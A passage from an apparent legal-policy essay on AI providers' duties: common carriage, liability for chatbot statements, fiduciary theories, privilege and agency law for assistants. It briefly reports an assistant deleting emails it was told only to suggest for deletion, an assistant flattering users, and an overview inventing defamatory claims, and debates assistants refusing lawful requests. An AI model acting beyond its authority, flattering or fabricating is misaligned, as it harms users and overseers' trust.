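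Competition protects users of coding tools better than it protects any one company that makes them. When Windsurf lost access, its users could move to a competitor, which was what Windsurf feared. Such companies get some security from openly released models, because they can run a copy that no developer can switch off, although some of these models' licences restrict large users.

Another argument for equal treatment does not depend on monopoly. A developer that invites businesses to build on its model has made a public offer, like an innkeeper who hung out a sign, and a customer who accepts may spend years on a product that works best with that model. Requiring several months' notice before the developer ends service might address this concern with less regulation than a full duty to serve.

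AI model providers do not yet have a common carriage duty. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) urge Congress and the states to adopt one. They note that Europe's Digital Markets Act already forbids some large platforms from favouring their own products, but that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

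### Neutral assistants, neutral answers

Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, proposes "assistant neutrality" to address how an assistant treats its user, which equal access to models would not settle. Phone and browser makers could still choose a default assistant, but users could easily assign the button or wake word to another one. Assistants would disclose the sources behind an answer, with links where feasible. Competing providers would get access to search indexes and important datasets on fair commercial terms. The public would see figures on how often answers name their sources.

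Srinivasan regards disclosure as the least intrusive way to discourage hidden favouritism. She relies on the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, and avoids telling providers how to rank information or design their products. A 2025 ruling against Google had already restricted exclusive contracts for its search engine and Gemini app, but it did not address how assistants construct answers.

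Her proposal would help a reader who wants to check a claim, or a publisher whose work an assistant has summarised. It would do less for the shopper in the $450 purchase, because a link to the chosen seller accurately shows the price but not the cheaper offer or the provider's commission. Being able to switch assistants easily would help only once the shopper suspects a problem.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that uses "neutrality" in a different sense. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's leading example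 of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

A telephone company is ideologically neutral because it carries every opinion without examining it. The order instead calls for answers that leave out certain judgements, so somebody must decide which judgements are ideological. Its accuracy requirement is closer to an agent's duty of care than to any duty a carrier owes. The federal government has more freedom as a customer than Texas had as a regulator, because a developer can decline to sell to it. But a developer that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change its model for all customers than to maintain a separate federal version.

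### The case for carriage

A few developers now decide which lawful requests a large share of commercial AI products will answer. The blogger vrypan objects to this. He compares AI models to the telephone network, whose owners could charge customers to recover their investment but could not decide which lawful calls people made or what businesses people built on the network. He thinks customers who pay for an output should be free to use it for any lawful purpose.

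He includes distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Developers' terms often forbid customers from using distillation to compete with them. He accepts that a right to distil would probably raise prices, because developers could no longer sell cheaply without subsidising future competitors. The telephone comparison is weakest here, because callers could not copy the network by making many calls, whereas a company that distils a model can acquire much of what the developer paid to create. A legislature could grant equal access without granting a right to distil.

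Common carriage also spares people from having to justify their requests. A novelist writing a murder scene and a parent childproofing a kitchen may both ask which household chemicals are deadly, and a carrier would not ask either of them why. A provider that tries to judge what is good for its users will sometimes be wrong, and if many products depend on one developer's model, users may encounter the same mistake in several of them.

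Equal access matters most to customers with little bargaining power. A bank can negotiate a contract that guarantees supply, but a two-person start-up has to accept the standard terms. Published prices and a right to the same service would give the start-up some of the security that the bank gets from its contract.

### The case against carriage

A social platform can show posts in the order they arrived, as Florida's lawyers suggested, but an AI assistant has no comparable neutral default. An answer to whether someone should rent or buy a home has to include some considerations, omit others and put one first. Presenting both sides at equal length is also a choice, and a bad one when the evidence strongly favours one side. A regulator that required neutral answers would have to decide what neutrality meant for each subject, which is roughly what Judge King thought a court should not do for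 search results.

Providers also have to refuse some requests. A telephone company gives two burglars planning a break-in only a connection, but a model might write the plan for them. The law never required railways to accept every dangerous cargo, and Ramzanali and Rajan likewise allow exceptions. But a developer could exclude a competitor and call it a security measure. If regulators demand proof before every refusal, the developer will respond too slowly to real attacks, but if they accept its word, the duty to serve will protect few of the customers it was written for. Reviewing refusals afterwards, against policies the developer has already published, seems the most workable compromise, though a start-up might go out of business while it waits for a review.

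The last objection is that providers may have a free speech right in what their assistants write. *Moody* gives them a respectable argument, especially if they train a model to follow written guidelines, because the U.S. Supreme Court relied on such guidelines when it protected Facebook's feed. A provider whose assistant just gives users what they seem to want has a weaker claim. Barrett's question is also harder to answer for an assistant than for a feed, because the assistant may write a sentence that nobody at the provider foresaw or approved.

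A duty to serve can survive a free speech challenge. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court let a state require a shopping centre to admit students handing out pamphlets. A rule about price, speed and access at the model layer has a good chance of surviving for a similar reason, because the developer must serve the customer but still decides how its model responds. The constitutional risk grows if the rule also bans refusals, since the government would then be requiring the model to write things its developer had chosen not to allow.

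## Assistants that advise: whose words they are and what the provider owes, 2022 to 2026

An equal-access rule would settle who may use a model, but not who is responsible for what it writes. Courts began to face the question of responsibility soon after businesses put chatbots on their websites. The companies in these cases mostly wanted a carrier's freedom from liability without its duty to serve everyone. They argued that the words were not really theirs or that readers could have checked them.

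### Whose words?

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that travellers could claim the lower rate after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's date. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for a refund within a week. Air Canada refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

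Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another. The airline's argument would have been weak even if a human employee had made the mistake, because a principal is normally responsible to outsiders for what its agent says within the agent's authority.

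Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a careless and inaccurate statement, reasonable reliance and a loss. The duty came from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. He awarded C$650.88, which he calculated as the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. The ruling did not rest on a duty of loyalty. If the chatbot had described the policy correctly, Air Canada could have kept the full fare of any customer who applied too late. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it.

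Air Canada controlled both the chatbot and the policy that the chatbot got wrong. Google had a better argument about its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because they draw on other people's pages. In January 2026, Google suggested "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam, to anyone who typed in the name of a Munich publisher. Accepting the suggestion produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. One source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

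The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google and then asked the Munich Regional Court I (2026) for an injunction. Google replied that it was a search engine that automatically displayed third parties' information. German case law holds a search engine liable for such information only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. Google added that informed users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly.

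The court ruled against Google on May 28. It found that the overview reworded and reordered the search results and, above all, contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Because Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, the court treated the text as Google's own statement. The European exemption for hosts therefore did not apply.

Germany's highest civil court had been lenient with search engines because nobody could use the internet without them, and because they have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to Google's overviews, because ordinary links already make the internet usable and Google can compare its summary with the sources without contacting anybody. They also noted that the publisher could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false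 claims.

The court answered the argument that users can check overviews by borrowing a rule from press law about people who read only the front page. A newspaper can be liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to verify every one. This reasoning applies well beyond search, because providers generally sell assistants as a way to save people the trouble of looking things up.

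The Munich court treated the text of Google's AI Overviews as Google's own when deciding liability, but gave it less weight as free expression. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges reasoned that an algorithm had produced the opinion and that it expressed no person's conviction. An American court had taken nearly the opposite view in *Zhang v. Baidu*, treating page-ranking software as a means of expressing its engineers' judgement. The German court's two positions are consistent, even if the result looks harsh on Google, because a company can be responsible for what its machine prints without anyone at the company believing it.

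The ruling is preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. The judges did not decide whether a provider must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained.

Four days later another German court, Berlin II, ruled in Google's favour in a trademark case. A perfume company objected to overviews that named its brands and pointed readers to cheaper "scent twins". SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges thought users would see the text as a search format, not as Google's own advertising. Google sells no perfume, and every statement in the overview had a link to a matching search result.

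Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds markedly different views of what a search company does, and prefers Berlin's. SKW Schwarz considers the rulings compatible, which seems right about the results, since one overview invented facts and the other did not. The judges do seem to disagree about whom readers think they are hearing from. Germany's highest civil court may settle part of this, because an appeals court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

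The Berlin court also saw no evidence that Google had steered readers towards particular sellers. A provider that took money for its recommendations could not count on the same result.

### A duty without a relationship

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned harm allegedly caused by Character.AI, an app that lets people talk with invented characters. The alleged harm did not necessarily involve false information. Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and within months he could hardly bear to be away from it. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on similar technology.

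The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the characters' words, that the app was a service and so outside product liability law, and that they had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a duty to protect him. They did not call themselves a conduit. Eric Goldman points out in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the First Amendment argument let the company avoid saying whose words the characters spoke. The company could then still deny being the publisher if somebody sued it for defamation.

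In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead, at a stage when a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Judge Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the app's output was speech. She relied on Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a task is left to a language model. Goldman objects that strings of words are obviously speech and that the judge should have asked who the speaker was. He is right that Barrett's question is about the speaker.

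Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. Goldman doubts that anyone can separate the two. Still, the distinction gives providers something to fix, because they can add an age check without deciding what every character may say.

Garcia argued that the company's control over its app created a special relationship with Sewell. Conway found no authority for that, since the precedents involved physical custody, such as a hospital's control of a confined patient. She relied instead on a general rule of Florida law that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, so a developer may be liable for a product that another company offers. The case settled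 before any court tested these rulings against evidence.

A provider can owe all these duties without owing a duty of loyalty. The duty not to spread damaging falsehoods protects strangers as well as customers, and the Munich publishers were not using Google when the overview defamed them. Florida's rule about foreseeable risks also protects strangers.

Suppose someone with $20,000 asks an assistant where to open a savings account. It recommends a bank that pays 3.8% and describes the account accurately. It leaves out a bank that pays 4.1%, because the first bank pays the provider for each new customer. The user loses $60 a year, but the assistant said nothing false and nobody was injured. Consumer protection law might cover the hidden payment, but the reasoning in *Moffatt*, *Garcia* and the Munich case would help this user very little.

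Calling the assistant an agent helps only if one also says whose agent it is. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that a company would be liable for the mistakes of writers it hired, and should not escape liability by replacing them with software. This is a good reason to make the company pay for errors, but it means that the assistant represents the provider, just as a shop assistant represents the shop. Air Canada's customers could hardly have expected its chatbot to represent anyone else. However, someone who pays a monthly fee for a general assistant and tells it about a divorce may well expect it to be on their side.

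### Where loyalty might come from

Anyone who argues that a provider owes a user loyalty has to explain why it owes that user more than it owes everybody. Marks believes that fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation from the client, and vulnerability that comes from trust. He thinks assistants that companies market as advisers, therapists or companions have these features, which social media platforms lacked.

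Besides marketing, design and users' actual reliance, Marks would have courts consider how the system presents itself in conversation. This last factor is new because an assistant, unlike a hammer, can make promises. Suppose a company's note-taking app tells a worried user to leave the decision about her pension to it, because it only wants what is best for her. Under Marks's theory, that statement could still help create a fiduciary duty for the company, even if no manager approved it and no advertisement mentioned pensions.

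The duty would be limited to what the system took on. "A doctor bot is not a doctor," Marks writes, and its provider does not acquire all of a doctor's obligations. The provider would owe competence suited to what the system was built to do and can do. It would also have to keep users' information confidential, and could not take kickbacks or exploit users' emotional reliance. Marks places systems on a spectrum, from those that companies market for roles fiduciaries have traditionally filled to those to which users attribute an authority the system never claimed.

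In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) begins with the power a company keeps over users after they sign up. The company can change the assistant's memory, its personality, or when the assistant intervenes in a worrying conversation. Users cannot see how the company makes these choices, and the longer they use the assistant, the more they have invested in it. Lange does not think this power is enough to create a fiduciary duty, since employers have similar power over their staff. The company must also have undertaken to act for the user. He argues that it does so by designing an assistant that expresses concern for users and invites them to depend on it.

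Lange looks at what the assistant is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long the company expects people to keep using it. If these amount to an undertaking, the company owes loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and only the strictness of the duties varies. He thinks a general assistant qualifies if someone has used it for months, given it custom instructions and trusted it with personal details. That would include a large share of regular users.

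Good faith and candour, as Lange uses them, fill a gap in the older law. An update can change an assistant's personality overnight, which does not happen with an ordinary agent. If a company made its companion app colder because shorter replies cost less, candour would require it to warn users in advance and give reasons. Good faith would require a reason consistent with the relationship users had invested in, and saving money on computing probably would not qualify.

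Lange's duty of loyalty is stricter than anything in the court rulings, because a company can breach it without harming anyone. He gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits, and who is in breach even if the venture succeeds. For an assistant, he distinguishes feedback that shows whether users benefited, which creates no conflict, from measures of how long they stay or how much they spend. A company that uses measures of time or spending to shape its assistant's answers has a conflict of interest. Under this duty, it must eliminate the conflict if possible, or otherwise keep it from influencing design, for instance by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant treats users. If neither works, it must stop the conflicted activity.

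Lange thinks this is harder for assistants than for financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while engagement can be part of what an assistant learns to maximise. He overstates the contrast, since in the annuity market commissions influenced what brokers sold far more than customers' interests did. His remedy also leaves out informed consent. A language app that nags people to practise every day is designed to bring them back, and many of them chose it for that reason.

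Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, as Marks summarises their theory, see AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" that the law should judge by objective standards rather than by state of mind. An objective standard compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of intent. Where AI performs a fiduciary's function, the law would apply a fiduciary's standard.

This would help where Grimmelmann's honesty test does not, such as when an assistant has picked up a bias in training. A court could ask whether a loyal adviser would have made the same recommendation. This should be easiest in fields that already have rules for human advisers, such as finance. Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026) reports that Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross propose research in that field on turning duties of care and loyalty into compliance software,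 with regulators' help.

Marks objects that Ayres and Balkin assume an answer to the question of when an AI system counts as performing a fiduciary's function. Before applying their standard to the savings account, a court would have to decide whether the assistant was advising the user or just answering a question.

The table applies the three theories to imaginary users.

| | Marks | Lange | Ayres and Balkin |
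|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks a general assistant, once, how long to boil an egg | No fiduciary duty, since nothing in the exchange invites special trust | No fiduciary duty, since there is no lasting reliance | An objective standard of care, but not a fiduciary one |
| Someone has a first conversation with an app sold as a therapist | Probably a fiduciary duty, because of the marketing, if the user relies on it | Probably all four duties, if the company designed the app for continuing support | A fiduciary standard, if the app does a therapist's work |
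| After eight months of sharing personal finances, someone asks a general assistant about a mortgage | Depends on how the assistant presented itself and how far the user relied on it | All four duties | A fiduciary standard, if this counts as financial advice |

Marks and Lange also differ about which company owes the duties. Marks puts them on the business that offered the system to the user, which is normally the provider. Lange assigns them according to control, so two companies can share them. For example, a start-up might offer a budgeting assistant built on another developer's model, which flatters users about their spending because training rewarded flattery. Marks would hold the start-up responsible. Lange would hold the developer responsible for the training and the start-up for whatever it could monitor or change. Marks's rule is simpler for users, who may never have heard of the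 developer, but Lange's puts pressure on the company that can correct the fault. A court could combine the two rules by letting the user sue the start-up and the start-up recover from the developer.

### What the contracts say

Loyal Agents, a Stanford research project, reviewed the consumer terms of service for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on April 19, 2026. It classified all four as "implicit risk allocation", meaning that they leave users with most of the risk of relying on the output and accept no duty of loyalty. Paying for a subscription made no real difference. Google's terms limit its liability to the greater of $200 or twelve months' fees, and xAI's to the greater of $100 or the fees paid. The loss of a pension would exceed either limit, though a $60 loss on a savings account would not.

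The researchers found no clause in any of the consumer terms that expressly denies an agency or fiduciary relationship, but they did find such clauses in business contracts. OpenAI's agreement with business customers, for example, describes the two sides as independent contractors and not as agents. So companies with their own lawyers are told plainly where they stand, while ordinary users have to work it out from warranty disclaimers. The missing clause leaves users room to argue that the provider owes them a duty of loyalty, but it does not create that duty.

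Marks and Lange both argue that a company's standard terms cannot cancel trust that the company set out to create. Existing law partly supports them, since courts look past labels. But the English car finance ruling shows that judges can be reluctant to infer a duty of loyalty from an offer to help. They could be just as reluctant when an assistant is merely warm and attentive, since good salespeople are too. Marks's argument is strongest where the company has advertised the assistant as working for the user.

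Terms may also affect whether a user reasonably relied on an answer. Anthropic's terms tell users to confirm what Claude writes. Few people read such terms, so a warning inside the answer, next to the doubtful claim, should count for much more. The Munich Regional Court I counted against Google the lack of any indication in the overview itself that it might be unreliable. Terms do not protect a provider against people who never accepted them, such as the publishers in that case.

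A provider can use its terms to accept duties as well as to avoid them. Loyal Agents proposes that providers take on defined duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, and notes that a company building on someone else's model can do this even if the model's developer does not. The start-up with the budgeting assistant could promise never to take money from banks, but it would find it harder to promise that the model itself had no biases.

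### Eggs, chest pain and vapes

Most questions that people ask an assistant involve no special trust. If every answer made the provider a fiduciary, the term would lose its meaning, and providers would have good reason to refuse to discuss anything important. With general assistants, it is difficult to decide when a fiduciary duty should apply, because the same person may ask about cooking eggs and, an hour later, about a mortgage.

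Lange attaches the duties to the whole relationship once it is deep enough, so nobody has to classify each question, and loyalty burdens the provider little when a question is trivial. But this approach works poorly for new users in serious trouble. A man who opens an assistant for the first time because his chest hurts has no history with it, and he may depend on the answer more than any regular user does. Marks's approach, which looks at the role the system took on in the conversation, can cover him if the assistant starts to behave like a medical adviser. An ordinary duty of care would also cover him and is probably enough, because he needs a competent answer and nobody is paying the provider to skew it. A duty of loyalty adds most when the provider stands to gain from the advice.

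A fiduciary duty could also go wrong in the opposite direction, if providers used it to overrule their users. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), Jacob Erickson argues that companies acquire fiduciary responsibilities when they design assistants to behave like human advisers. He considers a user who asks for tips on the best vape. An assistant devoted to the user's health might refuse, but Erickson thinks it should answer, perhaps with a warning, and refuse only in extreme cases such as serious crimes. To decide which cases are extreme, he would consider how severe and likely the harm is, whether it comes suddenly or builds up over years, and whether it affects other people.

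These are sensible considerations, but it also matters which kind of fiduciary the provider resembles. One of Erickson's examples is a parent or guardian, who may overrule a child. An agent has much less freedom to overrule a client. A good lawyer who thinks a lawsuit is a waste of money says so, but files it if the client insists and the claim is honest. Users have some protection against paternalism if the law treats providers as agents, and less if it treats them as guardians.

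Some users slide into delusions or dependence over weeks, in a way that no single conversation shows. Lange argues that a provider must look for such patterns across its users, and is at fault for missing those it could have known about. He admits that this gives the company more power over users, because it has to watch them more closely. He wants outside experts to review the monitoring, and wants companies to justify changes they make for users' own good and offer alternatives where possible. These measures would restrain the company, but it would still hold detailed records of users when they were most vulnerable.

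### Whether chats are confidential

Attorney-client privilege usually lets a client keep what she tells her lawyer out of court. The related work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that neither protected a defendant's exchanges with Claude.

After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Bradley Heppner used Claude to produce documents about his situation. FBI agents with a warrant searched his home and seized about 31 of them, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026). Judge Rakoff and the lawyers on both sides knew of no earlier case on whether such chats are privileged.

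One objection to Heppner's claim of privilege gave Epstein Becker Green's *Claude Is Not an Attorney* its title. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections* reports another, that Heppner had given information from his lawyers to a publicly available tool. A client who repeats a lawyer's advice to a friend can lose the privilege in much the same way.

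The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) stresses that Rakoff applied the ordinary rules and did not hold that using AI always destroys the privilege. The result might have been different if a lawyer had directed the work. American courts have long extended the privilege to some specialists who help a lawyer advise a client, such as accountants, and Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* suggests that this is the best available route for extending it to AI. The lawyer would have to actually direct the work, not just label it that way afterwards. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* adds that business versions of an assistant, with promises of confidentiality, may fare better than public ones. It also lists *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a ruling that protected work product prepared with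 AI.

None of this refutes the argument that providers should owe a duty of confidentiality, because confidentiality differs from privilege. A stockbroker may not sell a client's secrets, but can generally be made to reveal them in court. If Anthropic had been Heppner's fiduciary, it could not have traded on what he typed, but the agents would still have found the documents, because they took them from his home, not from Anthropic. Balkin's proposal that the police should need a warrant for data held by an information fiduciary would not have helped Heppner either, since the agents had a warrant.

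Only legislatures and courts can create a privilege, and they have usually reserved it for a few relationships in which they want people to speak freely, such as those with lawyers, doctors and clergy. Extending it to every assistant would make a great deal of ordinary evidence unavailable. It would be easier to justify a narrower privilege for people who use an assistant to prepare their own defence because they cannot afford a lawyer.

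Providers can address the misunderstanding without new law. Loyal Agents notes that Google already has a confidentiality warning for Gemini in its online privacy pages. Someone who has just received a subpoena is unlikely to look there. If a user starts to describe a criminal case, the assistant could immediately say that prosecutors may be able to read the conversation and suggest asking a lawyer first.

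## Assistants that act for users: agency law and the right to enter a shop, 2024 to 2026

A user can ignore bad advice from an assistant, but she loses that protection when the assistant carries out the task itself. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an assistant that ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser, much as a person would. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls it a watershed. Amazon, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have since put similar assistants into browsers and apps.

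When an AI assistant books a hotel room for its user, the law has to settle whether she must pay the bill and whether any company is liable to her if the booking was a bad one. The law also affects hotels and shops, which may not want to deal with the assistant at all.

### Consent, benefit and control

Suppose a user tells an assistant to book two nights in Lisbon for under $600 and lets it charge her card. Whether anyone is then her legal agent depends on three elements: mutual consent, action on her behalf, and her right of control.

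The user's consent is easy to establish. Software cannot consent because it is not a legal person, so the other party's consent has to come from a company. A provider that advertises an assistant for booking travel and then accepts the user's instruction has arguably consented by its conduct. Its lawyers would reply that it agreed only to supply software.

An agent must act on the user's behalf, which distinguishes it from a seller. A travel company that buys rooms and resells them at a profit acts for itself, even if it helps the user. An assistant that books in the user's name and with her card seems to act for her. The AI search company Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was harder to classify. Kaba (2025) alleges in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter he wrote as Amazon's lawyer, that in November 2024 Perplexity ordered goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it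 managed itself. If so, Perplexity was arguably the buyer, and Kaba warned that recipients might have trouble returning the goods.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think the missing element of agency is the user's control over the assistant. The user can set a budget and press stop, but she has no say in how the developer trained the model or when the provider updates it. Their test seems too strict, since agency law has never required complete control. A client can tell her lawyer to settle a case but cannot direct the lawyer's reasoning, and the lawyer is still her agent. If courts required close supervision, the duty of loyalty would not apply when a user left the assistant to work alone, which is when she most needs that protection.

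The right to give instructions doesn't guarantee that an assistant will follow them. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, had deleted emails after she told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. A human agent who did this would have exceeded their authority and could owe compensation. But users who run open-source software on their own computers may have no provider to claim against.

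### An order that nobody read

American law on electronic transactions can bind a user to a purchase her assistant makes, such as a $580 room booking, even if no company is her agent. The main statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, is a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", but treats it as a tool. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. A federal statute of 2000, known as E-SIGN, similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because software helped to make it, as long as the software's act is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

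The commentary to the 1999 law describes something like today's assistants. It says that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts to adapt the definition.

Attribution is harder when the assistant departs from its instructions. If it orders two hundred chairs instead of two, the shop can point out that the order came from the user's account, through software she chose, and the user can reply that she authorised only two. An English court excused the sender of a garbled telegram in 1870, but the shop has the stronger case under the tool theory, because people usually bear the consequences of the tools they use.

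The 1999 law lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if that program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. For example, she might type 100 instead of 10 on a website that has no confirmation page. She must promptly tell the other party, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from what she received. A shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

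This rule fits assistants badly. The user didn't deal with the shop's software herself, and the error may have been the assistant's. A court might generously treat the assistant's error as hers. But most shops show a summary of the order before payment, and that probably counts as a chance to correct the error, even though only the assistant saw it. She would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which helps most when the other side knew or should have known that something was wrong. An order for two hundred dining chairs from a household account might qualify. The shop's ordinary returns policy would often help her more than the law of mistake.

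These statutes divide losses between the user and the shop. They do not determine whether the user can recover her loss from the provider, whose terms probably leave most of the risk with her.

### Candidates for the legal agent

The provider is the most natural candidate for the user's agent, because it deals with her and accepts her instructions. The developer of the underlying model may never have heard of her, so it is hard to say that it consented to act for her. A third company could take on the role by contract, as Stern and Greenwood suggest. There may also be no agent at all, in which case the user has simply used a complicated tool to buy a room.

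*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper on this problem, points out that control is split among the developer, the provider and the host (the company whose computers run the software). Suppose an assistant booked the wrong dates because the developer's model misread a calendar, the host lost part of the conversation, and the provider had set the assistant to skip confirmation. The user instructed only one of these companies, and none of them controlled the whole process.

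Under agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. A provider that accepted the role of agent could therefore be responsible to the user for the whole booking. But the provider would have to accept that role first, and a court might see the developer as an ordinary supplier.

Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of delegation to identify the problems that arise when one party acts for another. His argument does not depend on finding a legal agent. The agent usually knows more than the principal, has discretion with unclear limits, may have other interests, and may pass the work to someone else. In one of his examples, a user tells an assistant to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which platforms the assistant may use, whether it may delegate some of the work,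 or when it should ask for consent.

Riedl and Desai regard such gaps partly as a design problem. Agency law fills them with implied authority, which lets an agent do what the task reasonably requires in light of what the principal would want. Computer scientists face a similar problem when they build a system to pursue a goal that isn't fully specified. But Riedl and Desai found that computer science had paid too little attention to loyalty and to the outsiders who deal with an agent. Designers can therefore use agency law as a specification. The assistant that paid $450 when another shop charged $425 would not meet that specification.

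Any company can adopt this specification without waiting for a court to decide whether the company is a fiduciary. But if the company later abandons the specification, users may have no claim.

Principals usually control agents by rewarding good results, watching what they do, and dismissing or suing them when they misbehave. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a huge scale. A commission does not motivate a program, and a user cannot check hundreds of price comparisons made in a minute. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to support the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability.

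His doubts about incentives and enforcement apply less to the provider, which does care about money and lawsuits. The annuity studies suggest that a duty on companies can change what they sell. His doubts about monitoring are more serious, because a provider may struggle to explain why its assistant chose one hotel over another.

### A duty limited to the task

Genasci Smith and colleagues describe agency law as a template for a duty of loyalty, "not the automatic source of the duty". They want Congress to impose it on both developers and providers, since software has no money to pay a judgment. The statute would create at least four obligations:

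- Companies would disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the assistant's decisions, such as referral fees or a share of revenue.
- They would not let the assistant steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
- They would use data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use, such as advertising or model training.
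- They would get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive fields such as financial services.

They acknowledge that disclosure alone would do little, because the user may never see the options the assistant rejected. The second obligation addresses this. Their example is an assistant that reserves an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper hotels with better reviews. But the word "materially" weakens the obligation, as a similar word did in the Data Care Act. If the affiliated hotel in Lisbon cost $5 more, the provider could say the difference was too small to matter.

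The obligation on data is stricter, because a company could breach it even without harming the user, for instance by using its assistant's purchases to learn about competitors. Genasci Smith and colleagues keep the consent requirement narrow, because an assistant that asked permission at every step would save its user little work.

The framework would apply only when an assistant acts for a user with delegated authority, and only within that authority. It is modeled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, an American pensions law that makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A provider would owe the user loyalty while its assistant booked a hotel, but not while it answered the same user's question about the history of Lisbon. This avoids having to judge how deep the whole relationship has become, which Lange's theory requires.

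The limit also leaves a gap. A provider could have its assistant choose the hotel and fill in the form, leave the last click to the user, and argue that it had only given advice. A biased choice would harm the user just as much. Congress could close the gap by covering recommendations that a user is likely to accept without checking. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with fields such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist, so ordinary shopping might not be covered at first.

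They don't expect private lawsuits to enforce the duty adequately, because users rarely notice when an assistant disloyally steers them and each loses only a little. They recommend privacy legislation that would limit an assistant to the data and system access its task requires, and a duty to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. They also want technical standards that let a bank or shop verify who the user is, which company controls the assistant, and what the user has authorised. At present an assistant often logs in with its user's credentials, so the shop can't tell them apart.

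One of their examples of a conflicted assistant is Amazon's "Buy for Me", introduced in April 2025, which buys products from other shops' websites while the customer stays in the Amazon app. They think Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in its app, collect data on purchases from competitors and favour its advertisers. Later that year, Amazon went to court to keep another company's assistant out of Amazon's shop.

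### Comet in the Amazon store

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an assistant that can shop for her. When she asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

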